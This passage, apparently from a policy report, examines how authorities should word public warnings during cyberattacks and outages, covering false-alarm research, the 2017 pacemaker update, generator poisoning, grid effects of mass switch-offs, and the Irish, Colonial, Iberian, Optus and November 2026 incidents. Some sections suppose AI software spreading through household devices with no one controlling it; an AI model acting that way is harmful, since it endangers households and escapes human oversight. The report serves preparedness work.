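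No household received a warning in any of these exercises, so they only recorded officials' opinions. "More useful" means that officials thought it would be more useful, and the American players' concern about panic is likewise evidence about officials. Evidence about the public has to come from real disasters.

### Panic, false alarms and admitting ignorance

Sociologists have looked for mass panic in disasters since the 1950s and seldom found it. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, concluded after decades of fieldwork that people in danger rarely flee without regard for others. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher (2009) studied survivors' accounts of the 2005 London bombings and found far more helping than selfishness, including among strangers trapped underground.

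A cyber warning could set off a rush to buy supplies. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, drivers in the south-eastern United States queued to fill their tanks, and many filling stations ran dry. Each driver was behaving reasonably, since the pumps might be empty if they waited. Staying silent would not solve the problem, because people notice queues. Officials would do better to say how long supplies should last, if they know, and to ask people to buy only what they normally would.

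False alarms are a better reason for caution, though the evidence is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' own estimates of the rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

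The first study counted casualties, which matter most, but it couldn't observe why people died. The second relied on people's own accounts of what they do, and they may have described their behavior as better than it is. Both concern a hazard that produces many warnings. A country that has never sent an emergency cyber warning has no record of false alarms, so people may judge the whole system by the first warning. This is a reason to word that warning carefully, and perhaps to keep its request small.

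Officials also fear that people will trust them less if they admit what they don't know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, by telling readers how uncertain various published figures were. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The experiments didn't ask readers to do anything, so they are stronger evidence for being open about uncertain facts than for giving tentative instructions. A warning can admit uncertainty about the facts and still give a clear instruction, such as "We do not yet know why the water is contaminated. Do not drink it."

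### How much evidence a request needs

Meteorologists have a rule for acting on an uncertain forecast, called the cost-loss model. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. If the probability of the danger is p, the precaution saves more than it costs on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

In the January attack on heating controllers, finding out how to run the boiler by hand might take a household ten minutes, worth about £3. If knowing this would save an affected household £300 of trouble, the request is worth making once each household's chance of being hit passes 1%. Disconnecting the controller might cost £60 in lost heating and inconvenience, so asking households to do that to prevent the same loss is worthwhile only above a 20% chance. The figures are invented, but comparing each request's cost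 with the loss it prevents shows why an authority can justify a modest request long before a drastic one.

The rule has gaps. Nobody can supply a reliable p for a new kind of attack. The cost should include any trust lost through a false alarm, and the loss should include harm to strangers, which may be nearly all of the loss from a botnet. Where people could die, L is so large that even a small probability justifies a costly precaution, as long as the precaution isn't itself dangerous.

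Waiting for better evidence also does harm. If infections double every three days, a day's delay means about 26% more infected devices. That delay may be justified if it avoids sending millions of people a wrong instruction, but waiting a day to tell drivers that their brakes may fail would be indefensible. The deadline for a warning depends on how soon people could get hurt, which may have little to do with how fast the software spreads.

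### Openness in outages, restraint in attacks

On 2 September 2026, CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Communicating Under Pressure*, a guide for companies whose services have failed. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* (2026) traces the guide to an outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles about a fifth of web traffic. In November 2025, a routine change to Cloudflare's database permissions made a file too large for the software that read it, and much of the web was unreachable for about six hours. People could only speculate about the cause until Cloudflare confirmed that it was an accident.

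CISA and its partners advise companies to say what they know and what they don't, to put a time on each update, and to keep issuing updates even when there is nothing new. Companies should avoid vague phrases like "service degradation". If customers don't need to do anything, the company should tell them so, which is easy to forget and would save many people unnecessary work. This is advice from experienced agencies, not research, and most of it would suit a government too.

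The agencies recommend openness by default when an outage isn't malicious. During an attack, or even when a company only suspects one, they recommend sharing less detail, because too much could hamper the investigation, encourage further attacks or lead the attacker to change tactics before the defenders are ready.

In the first hours, nobody may know which kind of event it is. If authorities stayed silent whenever they suspected an AI-enabled attack, they would stay silent during almost any large outage, because such attacks are now common enough to suspect. They can avoid this by withholding only what an attacker could use. An attacker who has turned off the heating already knows that it is off, but may not know how much the defenders have discovered or which of the attacker's servers the police are watching. Households don't need those details. Authorities can tell people about the consequences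 and how to protect themselves, whichever kind of event it is.

Sometimes an instruction to the public also gives attackers useful information. A capable attacker can learn from an update which flaw the manufacturer has fixed. The Canadian cyber centre warns that attackers can now exploit a weakness within minutes, so people who are slow to update have little time. The manufacturer should therefore have the update ready to install before anyone announces it. If there is no update and owners can only disconnect their devices, officials must choose between alerting the attacker and leaving owners exposed. They should warn owners if people could be injured.

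### Instructions that hold whoever is responsible

The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning those they would choose whoever the culprit was. Smith and colleagues list strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These are jobs for governments, and some would be very expensive.

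Some instructions for households also hold no matter who is responsible, but they can still depend on how the attack works. "Install the latest update" is good advice against criminals, spies and runaway software, unless the attacker has broken into the manufacturer's update system. In that case, following the advice spreads the attack.

| Instruction | What officials should know first | When it could be wrong |
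|---|---|---|
| Keep away from a machine that is moving unexpectedly | That such machines are behaving dangerously | If moving away takes people into greater danger, such as traffic |
| Do not drink the tap water | A test result or another credible sign of contamination | If the water is safe and people have nothing else to drink |
| Use the manual controls instead of the app | That the manual controls work | If the attacker can override them |
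| Change the default password | That the device still obeys its owner | If the attacker is already inside and the change doesn't remove them |
| Install the latest update | That the update system is secure | If the attacker controls the updates |
| Disconnect the device | What depends on it | If someone needs it for heat, medical care or calling for help |

Officials can issue the first two instructions on evidence of danger alone. The other four require talking to the manufacturer, so it helps to have its night-time phone number. Disconnection needs the most checking of the six, even though it looks the most cautious.

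Some advice holds even if there has been no attack. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that criminals would exploit banking outages by calling people and pretending to be from their bank. Hanging up and calling the number on the back of the card is sensible whether a hostile state or a botched update caused the outage.

If officials believed that a foreign state was about to follow a cyberattack with missiles, they would need to tell people to take shelter. That instruction should go in a separate warning, because the reason for it would be the missiles rather than the cyberattack.

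### Whether to say that AI is involved

The main reason to mention AI early is honesty. People will speculate, and if a newspaper reveals a week later that officials knew an AI was spreading through household devices, the public will wonder what else they kept back. Players in the RAND exercise worried about how people would react to learning that an AI was involved. Officials should address that worry by planning the announcement rather than withholding the information.

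However, early claims about AI are easy to get wrong. In late 2026, Theresa Payton, a former White House technology chief, told Newsweek that "weaponized AI" was "being pointed right at us", while US officials had no evidence that the recent run of disruptions was coordinated or malicious. Few readers would act differently if they knew AI was involved, and mentioning it takes up space in a short alert and may lead them to look up what it means before they act.

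The first message should normally leave out AI without denying that it was involved. For example, it could say, "Some heating controllers have stopped working properly. We do not yet know why." Calling the incident a cyberattack this early might be inaccurate. If asked directly about AI, an official can say that investigators are looking into it.

Officials should mention AI once they have confirmed its role and it affects what people should do or expect. For example, they could say, "The software attacking these controllers uses AI to adapt to different models. Yours may be affected even if it is not on the list." They should also tell the public if nobody is directing the software, because there may be no one to arrest or negotiate with and the disruption could last longer. They can call it "AI software that no one is controlling" rather than "rogue" or "Super Intelligence," which add alarm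 without helping people decide what to do.

This advice rests on judgement, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could show two groups the same alert, with a sentence about AI added to one version, and compare what people understand and intend to do.

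## Instructions that cause harm

A poorly considered instruction about a device can injure people, not just confuse them. Suppose an agency learns that hostile software is spreading through household gadgets and tells everyone to "switch off all internet-connected devices until further notice". The instruction is clear and would probably slow the spread, but it could also leave a frail couple without heating in January and cut off the telephone they would use to call an ambulance.

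### What people lose when they switch something off

Power cuts give some idea of who would suffer if people were told to turn off equipment. According to a review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, they can lead to more ambulance calls and emergency visits from people who rely on ventilators and oxygen equipment. People probably wouldn't turn off their own ventilators because of a text message. They are more likely to turn off equipment whose importance is less obvious, such as the router that sends a sleeping child's glucose readings to a parent's phone.

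Losing the heating usually harms people more slowly, which leaves some time to correct the instruction. Guidance on alarms is harder to get right. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2026) recommends interconnected smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, which all sound when one does. Some connect by wire or their own radio signal and others use the home network, and few householders know which kind they have. Someone who reads "disconnect your smart devices" might reasonably take the battery out of an alarm.

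Cutting power to a connected door lock could shut the owner out on a winter night or delay a fire crew if the lock has no ordinary key and that model stays locked when it loses power.

In many homes the telephone now runs through the router, so switching off the router also prevents emergency calls unless someone has a charged mobile and a signal. Personal alarms, the pendants that older people press after a fall, may use the same line. In December 2023 British phone companies agreed to pause forced moves to internet-based lines after some customers' alarms stopped working.

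A device may also need its connection to receive a repair. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviews 18 notices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued between 2013 and 2025. One from January 2017 concerned a home transmitter that sends readings from an implanted heart device to the patient's doctor. A flaw in the transmitter could have let an intruder reprogramme the implant. The FDA advised patients to keep the transmitter connected because the manufacturer was sending the fix through it. Unplugging it would have left the flaw in place and the doctor without readings, though many people would have guessed it was the safe choice. The advice would have been wrong if an attacker had controlled the updates, so officials can't rely on a general rule to choose between "unplug" and "stay connected".

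### The 2017 pacemaker recall

In August 2017 the FDA faced a harder case involving pacemakers from the same manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had since bought. The FDA's notice, reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), covered 465,000 devices in American patients. An intruder using equipment that anyone could buy might drain the battery or change the pacing. According to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), the intruder would have needed considerable skill and would have had to be near the patient. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed.

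The pacemaker "recall" was a software update, but a patient who saw the headline could easily have thought it meant surgery. The FDA and Abbott recommended against precautionary removal of the pacemakers.

The update took about three minutes, and a clinician had to install it in person. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA published the malfunction rates that St. Jude had seen in earlier updates. The last column of this table applies those rates to all 465,000 patients.

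| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The old software reloads because the update is incomplete | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 110 |
| The pacemaker loses diagnostic data | None reported | – |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Fourteen pacemakers stopped working and there were no known attacks, which is a good reason not to tell everyone to hurry. The cost-loss rule for weighing precautions still applies, but here the precaution can injure the patient, and the severity varies from person to person. If a pacemaker fails, a patient whose heart beats adequately without it needs a replacement, but one whose heart depends on it for every beat could die within minutes. The device's age and the patient's wishes also matter, so two people with the same model could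 sensibly make different choices.

This is why the FDA told patients to consult their doctors. A doctor could judge how much the patient relied on the pacemaker, record its settings before the update and check them afterwards. For patients who depended on constant pacing, the FDA suggested considering doing the update at a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement device available. It asked doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit, which also spread out the work. At three minutes each, 465,000 updates take more than 23,000 hours, not counting the rest of the appointment.

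Most patients seem to have declined or postponed the update. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* reports that about a quarter of 10,854 patients in one study got the update, and only 3.9% of 155 in a Canadian study. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites what appears to be the larger study and says that no pacing failures occurred. But at a rate of 0.003%, about 2,700 updates would produce an average of 0.08 complete failures, so researchers would have expected to see none, and the result offers little reassurance. Patients may have heard the risks and decided to wait, so the low uptake isn't necessarily a failure of communication.

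But the FDA was dealing with a flaw that nobody was known to be exploiting. If AI-driven software were already reprogramming pacemakers, waiting months for a routine appointment would be far too long. Urgent updates in properly equipped hospitals would become the better option, and cardiologists would have to decide which patients went first. "Ask your doctor" also works only if the doctor has an answer. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (2023), a US industry body, warned that people in healthcare often lack the knowledge to turn technical notices into advice for patients. Clinics therefore need their own briefing, preferably before patients start ringing.

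### Telling patients about a flaw

The FDA's *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (2021) draws on a meeting of its patient advisers and a review of four messages by people standing in for the public. It is not legally binding. Its most important point for emergencies is that a remedy can have its own risks, which messages should explain alongside the benefits. Like the guide for companies with outages, it advises telling people when they don't need to act. Messages should also say when a step is temporary or removes only part of the risk.

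The FDA prefers "no known exploits" to "no exploits" when nobody has a reliable way to detect one. It also found that readers mistook the name of a flaw for the name of a device. The FDA still wants the flaw's name in the title of a web page so people can search for it, but a short alert can omit it. Severity scores don't help patients either. CISA scored the main pacemaker flaw 7.5 out of 10, and the FDA points out that such scores were not designed to measure danger to patients.

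The FDA's sample notice, for an imaginary insulin pump, is mostly good. It describes the risk near the top, asks owners to update the software and lists the symptoms of too much and too little insulin. It also tells them to get medical help right away if the pump's settings change unexpectedly. But it doesn't tell them to keep using the pump. An emergency version should, because a frightened owner might take the pump off and interrupt their insulin, which is one of the two harms the notice warns an attacker could cause. In 2019 the FDA dealt with a real flaw that no update could fix, and 11 insulin pump models were recalled. According to Menon, patients were told to keep their pumps under their control while they waited for replacements, and to watch their glucose levels.

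The worry that people will disconnect things is realistic. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 Americans to imagine having a pacemaker with an internet connection that let doctors monitor them remotely. After hearing about a security flaw, 44.9% said they were likely to disable the connection, and almost as many said they were unlikely to. Disabling it would leave the pacemaker working, but doctors might miss an emergency. The share likely to disconnect was 31.2% among people who heard that an attack could expose their data and 52.7% among those who heard that it could physically hurt them.

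When participants heard both before and after the flaw's discovery that an attack was unlikely, 33.9% were inclined to disconnect the device, compared with 45.2% when they heard both times that the likelihood was unknown. This complicates the BBC News experiment's finding that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, because here people had a decision to make and seem to have taken "unknown" to mean something worse than "unlikely". An official who admits not knowing how likely an attack is should say in the next sentence whether to leave the device connected. The scenario was hypothetical, and only 6% of participants had a prescribed medical device.

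### What people use instead

People who lose heat or power look for a replacement, but engines, charcoal and fuel-burning heaters give off carbon monoxide, a gas that can kill and has no colour or smell. After an ice storm cut off power in Toronto in December 2013, the city's emergency departments diagnosed 98 cases of carbon monoxide poisoning, compared with between two and seven in each of the previous five years, according to *Assessing health impacts of the December 2013 Ice storm in Ontario, Canada*. Ottawa, which the storm missed, had one case.

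Generators caused 54% of non-fatal carbon monoxide poisonings in disasters and 83% of fatal ones, according to a study cited in *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health*. Heaters, stoves and grills were among the other causes. *Fatal Incidents Associated with Non-Fire Carbon Monoxide Poisoning from Engine-Driven Generators* (Hnatov, 2022) reports at least 770 American deaths between 2011 and 2021 in which a generator was the only source of the gas. Power outages accounted for 157 generator deaths, and another 139 followed power shut-offs, so these deaths can happen without a storm.

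These deaths show what a warning has to include. Of the deaths in houses for which investigators had the information, 68% happened where apparently nobody had tried to ventilate the exhaust. In the rest somebody had tried, and people died anyway, so "open a window" is bad advice. In 7% of the deaths the generator was outside the room or building where the victim was, but too close, for example near a window or in a shared hallway, so "use it outdoors" is incomplete. The CPSC tells people never to run a generator in a home, garage or shed, even with the doors open, and to keep it at least 20 feet from buildings with the exhaust pointing away. Hnatov knew of an alarm in only 40 deaths from generators and other engine-driven tools, and in 18 of those it didn't work.

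This evidence applies to a cyberattack better than most, because carbon monoxide is just as poisonous whatever stopped the heating. Any instruction that could leave a home cold or dark should include the generator warning in the same message, because a separate warning might arrive after someone has started a generator.

### When a million homes obey at once

An electricity grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations must produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. In Europe the current alternates 50 times a second, in time with the turning of large generators. If customers suddenly use less, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, which raises the frequency. A sudden increase in use lowers it. Automatic controls correct small errors within seconds. After a large error, equipment may disconnect to protect itself, which can make the imbalance worse.

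A single heater makes no difference to the power grid, but a few hundred thousand appliances switching together can match the output of a large power station. That estimate uses figures from Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor (2018), who studied what attackers could do with hijacked appliances and put a portable heater at about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) and an electric water heater at about 5 kW. Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick (2019) replied that the grid's protections make a general blackout much harder to cause than the earlier work implied. Both papers concern attackers, but a public instruction can lead people to switch the same appliances together.

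Suppose an official tells people to turn off their electric heating, and one million homes each cut their demand by 1.5 kW. Total demand would fall by 1.5 gigawatts (GW). Operators of the continental European grid keep enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW of supply or demand, so this would use about half of them. The reserves respond in proportion to how far the frequency is from 50 hertz, and are fully in use when it is off by 0.2 hertz. The frequency should therefore settle at no more than about 50.1 hertz, without a blackout. The same response from two million homes would use all of the reserves.

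This calculation assumes that every household follows the instruction within the same few seconds and was using 1.5 kW. It also assumes that the homes are spread across the continent, since a sudden drop in demand in one region could disrupt local lines well before the total reached 3 GW. Finally, it assumes that nothing else goes wrong, which is unlikely during an attack, when somebody may already be switching appliances on and off. A small island grid would have a far smaller safety margin.

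People reading an alert don't act within seconds, however. In the Boulder flood, the average delay was nearly two hours at best. Responses to an ordinary text message are therefore already somewhat staggered. The risk is greater when an official names an exact time or a manufacturer switches off every device from its servers.

On 5 April 2020, India's prime minister had asked households to turn off their lights at 9 pm for nine minutes. POSOCO, the national grid operator, reported that demand fell by about 31 GW, more than twice what it had expected. The grid coped because operators had two days to prepare and could quickly turn down hydroelectric stations. The government had also asked people to leave their other appliances running. An agency that gives a similar instruction without warning its grid operator shouldn't count on the same result.

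Deliberately staggering the switch-off is fairly simple. If the million homes switch off their heaters evenly over an hour, demand falls by 25 megawatts (MW) a minute. Alternatively, the agency could group homes by the last digit of the house number and have one group switch off every six minutes. If the digits are evenly spread and people keep to their turn, each group would remove about 150 MW, a twentieth of what the grid can absorb at once. Demand still falls by 1.5 GW in the end, but operators have time to turn power stations down. However, some homes remain exposed for most of an hour, which would be unacceptable if the heaters were catching fire.

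Switching heating back on can disrupt the grid more than switching it off. Suppose the 1.5 kW was an average from 3 kW heaters that run half the time. After a night without heating, every house is cold and nearly every heater runs at once. If a million homes switch back on together, they draw 3 GW, which is twice the demand they removed by switching off and all of the grid's allowance. The all-clear for heating may need to be staggered even if the original instruction didn't.

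### Five questions before release

These cases suggest five questions to answer before issuing an instruction. The table applies them to two instructions that sound equally harmless.

| Question | "Unplug your heating controller" | "Switch off your router" |
|---|---|---|
| Who could come to harm by obeying? | People whose boilers won't run without it | People who call for help or receive medical alerts through it |
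| Who could come to harm by not obeying? | Owners whose heating the attacker might turn off, and the targets of any junk traffic | Mostly strangers, if the attacker is using the router against them |
| What happens if everyone obeys at once? | Little with gas boilers, but a sudden fall in demand with electric heating | Mobile networks become busier, and many people can't open the official web page |
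| Can people undo it? | Usually, though some boilers may need a reset | Yes, but they may miss the message telling them to |
| Who should be exempt? | Homes that can't control the boiler by hand | Homes with no other way to call for help, or with medical equipment that uses the router |

The answers to the first two questions should include rough numbers as well as names. In an invented example, 500,000 homes have the controller and the attacker has turned off the heating in 1% of them, or 5,000. If 4% of the boilers can't run without a controller, an authority that told everyone to unplug it would cut off heating in up to 20,000 homes, four times as many as the attacker did. A manufacturer should be able to supply the real figures.

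The third question applies to more than electricity. Half a million people might call the same helpline or buy generator fuel on the same evening. The fourth question quickly rules out some ideas, including the proposal in RAND's exercise that civilians destroy dangerous machines. The fifth often shows that an instruction is too broad. A general order to switch off routers does badly on nearly every question, and an agency would do better to ask people to update their routers, provided that the update system is secure.

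The person who drafted the instruction will struggle to answer these questions alone. The manufacturer knows what stops working when people follow it, a health regulator knows which patients would be affected, and the grid operator knows how many homes can safely follow it at once.

### Whether exceptions make a message too long or too slow

Exceptions take up room. "Do not switch off medical devices, alarms or anything you need to call for help" uses 80 of the 360 characters in an American phone alert, or just under a quarter. But there is little sign that extra detail does harm. Thompson and colleagues gave some participants a long letter about the pacemaker flaw, modelled on real ones, and others a brief notice. Overall, length made no clear difference to how many wanted to disconnect, and 12.9% of those who read a long letter called the information incomplete, compared with 18.8% of those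 who read a brief notice. However, participants who had heard that the connection could detect a life-threatening event were slightly more likely to want it off after a long letter from the FDA. People can also read a letter at leisure, so these results don't establish how much they would take in from a phone alert.

Exceptions are risky because readers have to decide whether one applies to them, and some will get it wrong. A narrower instruction often avoids the problem. "Unplug your Acme security camera" needs no exception for ventilators, and it is shorter than "unplug all connected devices" followed by a list of devices to leave plugged in.

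The objection about delay is stronger when people could be hurt within minutes. But most of the answers don't depend on the attack, so officials can find out beforehand which boilers run by hand and which alarms need the router. During an incident, they then need to check only what is new. The FDA suggests preparing templates for the same reason. If officials still can't tell whom an instruction would injure, they can leave it out of the first message, warn people about the danger itself and say when the next update will come.

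Issuing an instruction without checking it may not save time. If the instruction is wrong, a correction has to reach everyone who followed it, including people who lost their internet connection because they switched off their routers.

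## What to tell people when services stop

When a service stops, people need another way to see a doctor, call for help, pay or get safe water. Most alternatives have less capacity than the service they replace, so the advice also has to cover what people should leave for others.

Criminals caused the failures at Ireland's health service and the Colonial fuel pipeline. The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the Australian phone outage of 2023 were accidents. No AI system is known to have caused any of the four.

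### Where to get care: Ireland, May 2021

Early on Friday 14 May 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) discovered that criminals were encrypting its computers, and it shut down its whole network to stop the damage spreading. By about 7 a.m. it had announced the attack and the shutdown on Twitter. It also said that Covid vaccinations were going ahead, so people due for one didn't need to worry that it had been cancelled.

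More specific advice followed during the day. The Rotunda, a Dublin maternity hospital, cancelled most outpatient visits but told women at least 36 weeks pregnant, and anyone with an urgent concern, to come in. Family doctors could no longer refer patients for Covid tests, so the HSE sent people to walk-in centres, which gave priority to those with symptoms. Emergency departments stayed open and warned of delays. The Rotunda's rule is a good model because a woman could tell whether to come in without ringing the hospital.

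"Contact your clinic" is weak advice when the clinic's phones run on the network that has just gone down. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review, describes how staff lost email and networked phones as well as patient records, and fell back on mobiles, paper and meetings in person. The review also found that the HSE had not planned for losing everything at once, and that it did not finish decrypting its servers until 21 September. Authorities may therefore have to keep giving advice on where to get care for months, and update it as each hospital recovers.

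PwC investigated the attack and the HSE's response, not the patients. There seems to be no good count of how many people travelled to cancelled appointments or stayed at home when they should have gone in.

### Fuel and hoarding: Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

The week before, on 7 May, another criminal group had attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US east coast. The company closed the pipeline as a precaution. On Monday 10 May, petrol demand in five south-eastern states was about 40% higher than a week earlier, according to the price-tracking firm GasBuddy. On Tuesday the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, told Americans that there was no reason to hoard petrol, just as there had been no reason to hoard toilet paper in 2020. The comparison was unfortunate because many people remembered the empty shelves.

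On Wednesday, two days after the rush began, the Consumer Product Safety Commission told people not to fill plastic bags with petrol and to use only containers approved for fuel. The warning was correct, and people shared it widely, partly because it was funny. At least one of the bag-filling videos circulating at the time dated from 2019, so the habit may have been rarer than it looked. But the danger was real, and the same day a Hummer burned out in Florida shortly after its driver had filled four fuel cans. The warning would have done more good in the first announcement.

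Colonial restarted the pipeline that evening. Shortages kept getting worse in some places, and by the end of the week nearly nine in ten filling stations in Washington, DC had no petrol. Fuel moves through a pipeline at little more than walking pace, so an announcement that the pipeline was open again also needed to include how long stations would take to refill.

A rush can empty the pumps even if drivers only fill their tanks and nobody stores fuel in cans. In a town with 10,000 cars, each with a 50-litre tank and using 4 litres a day, drivers normally buy 40,000 litres a day. If the tanks are half full on average and everybody fills up on the same day, they buy 250,000 litres, which is more than six days' normal sales.

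A threshold is easier for drivers to follow than "only buy what you need", which doesn't help much because every driver can honestly say they need a full tank. In an example with invented figures, where fuel levels are spread evenly between empty and full, asking drivers to wait until they are down to a quarter of a tank cuts the first day's sales to about 109,000 litres, or less than three days' worth. Asking only those above half a tank to wait would leave sales at nearly five days' worth. Rural drivers would need an exception, but the threshold makes a large difference, which an official can work out in advance.

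In 2022, the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed fining Colonial almost $1 million. It found that Colonial had not planned properly for running the pipeline by hand, which had probably made the shortages worse. It did not examine whether anyone's public messages had helped.

### Water

Drinking water can run short in the same way. Suppose a cyberattack stops the pumps in a town of 50,000 homes, and the water towers hold 7.5 million litres, about half a day's supply. If every household fills a 100-litre bath as a reserve, they take 5 million litres, two-thirds of what is left, and the hospital may run out of water. If each household is asked to bottle 10 litres instead, the total is 0.5 million litres. The usual planning figure for drinking is around 3 litres per person per day, so 10 litres would last a family of three a day.

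People also need to know what they can use tap water for. American utilities issue different notices for water that people should boil, water they should not drink even after boiling, and water they should not use at all. These notices are easy to mix up, so it is safer to address drinking, cooking, making baby formula, washing and flushing separately. Boiling kills germs but doesn't remove chemicals, which matters if an attacker has tampered with the dosing equipment, as in the chlorine example in CISA and FEMA's guide.

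### Power, phones and cash: Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. In a video that afternoon, the mayor of Madrid, José Luis Martínez-Almeida, asked residents to stay where they were if they could and to call the emergency number only if it was urgent. He told them to go to a police or fire station if nobody answered. At about six o'clock, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, asked people to travel as little as possible, keep phone calls short and rely on official information. He said the government had not ruled out any cause.

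Martínez-Almeida's instruction is the best substitute advice in these cases. It came early, when many phones still worked, and it still applied after the batteries in the mobile masts ran down. The request for short calls was useful for the same reason. Both were useful whether or not the blackout was an attack.

Many people had nothing to pay with. CaixaBank's researchers estimated that card and online spending fell by about a third that day, although some shops took cash. People queued for bottled water, torches and battery radios, and stood around parked cars to hear the news. Three members of one family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator they were using to run a breathing machine.

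Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, restored nearly all supply by the morning after the April 2025 blackout. The Spanish government's investigation in June 2025 blamed a runaway rise in voltage and found no sign of a cyberattack, and European grid experts later described the same chain of events. Both inquiries dealt with the grid, so evidence about how people responded comes mostly from news reports, which tend to cover queues more than people who stayed at home.

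### Calling for help: Australia, November 2023

Optus, one of Australia's main phone companies, lost its network at about four in the morning on 8 November 2023, after a routing change overwhelmed its equipment. About ten million customers had no service for most of the day. The company warned that its landlines could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number. It said that mobiles would get through if another company's signal was available, and that anyone who could not connect should find a relative or neighbour with a different phone.

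The advice about mobiles was wrong for some callers. A mobile with no signal from its own network will place an emergency call through any other network it can find. But some Optus masts kept transmitting while the core network behind them was down, so phones stayed connected to those masts and the calls failed. The communications regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach Triple Zero, and that Optus had failed to check on 369 of them. A government review recommended that masts stop transmitting when they lose their connection to the core network, so that phones can switch to another company's network.

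The technical substitute failed, but asking a neighbour with a different phone still worked. An alert that sends people to another network should also suggest trying a neighbour's phone, and probably going to the nearest police or fire station.

Optus had a worse failure in September 2025, when a botched firewall upgrade blocked 455 emergency calls over roughly half a day. Authorities linked deaths to the outage. Ordinary calls still went through, so customers had no reason to suspect a fault until they tried to call for help. Several rang Optus to report the problem, but its staff did not pass the reports on, and the company told the public only the following day. Public guidance cannot help, however well it is worded, if the people who know about a failure do not tell anyone.

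### Accidents and attacks

The Iberian and Australian cases are good evidence about substitutes for lost services, because a dead phone line has the same effect whatever the cause. They are poor evidence about what an opponent might do, since no one was trying to break the second network while Optus customers were borrowing phones, and no one cut Spain's power again that night. The Irish and Colonial cases did involve attackers, but those criminals wanted a ransom and did not go after the walk-in centres or the fuel lorries.

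Attackers may read public advice, so if an authority sends everyone to one website, payment app or helpline, that service becomes an obvious target. Software that can choose its next step could attack it the same day. It seems sensible to give people at least one substitute that needs no network, such as a place to go, a person to ask or cash. Officials should also be slower to promise a restoration time, because even if engineers can estimate how long it takes to restart power stations, nobody can estimate how long an intruder will keep interfering.

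Both Irish and American victims switched off their own systems, as is quite common in ransomware attacks. This means that somebody chose when the public lost the service. Even fifteen minutes' notice would let a press officer prepare the substitute advice.

### The United States, November 2026

When the November 2026 outages began, many people already expected an AI attack. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the failures and each organisation's explanation. Microsoft's email and other services went down on 12 November. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the US for more than four hours after work at a site in Arkansas flooded its network with data. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug on Monday the 16th, and the delays also affected other banks' customers. On Tuesday, an internal update took down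 some Apple services, and a classified network at the National Security Agency slowed during maintenance. Officials insisted that none of these failures was a cyberattack.

AI may still have contributed to the outages. Companies were rushing to fix security flaws that AI tools had found, and some of the fixes broke things, as Forlini (2026) explains in *'A failure of implementation'*. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly twenty times the previous year's figure, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Bank executives and NSA staff gave Congress the same explanation, according to an anonymously sourced account relayed by Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase did not blame AI in their statements.

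A careful official could have explained this in two sentences, but the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News on the Monday night that he believed "it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. He was passing on a theory from an industry contact he would not name. In the same interview, he said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*. Viewers could easily have concluded that a superintelligence was loose and that the government was playing it down.

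### Rumours of a secret emergency

Rumours were already spreading. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026), an article for the news service Stateline, gives the fullest account. It traces the rumours to a handful of real events: the outages, a Pentagon plan for bases to run for 90 days without the civilian grid, and a nationwide test of television and radio alerts on 17 November. TikTok videos combined these into a claim that a 90-day blackout would start that day. One video altered footage of President Trump to make him seem to announce it, and the account that shared it was also promoting cryptocurrency.

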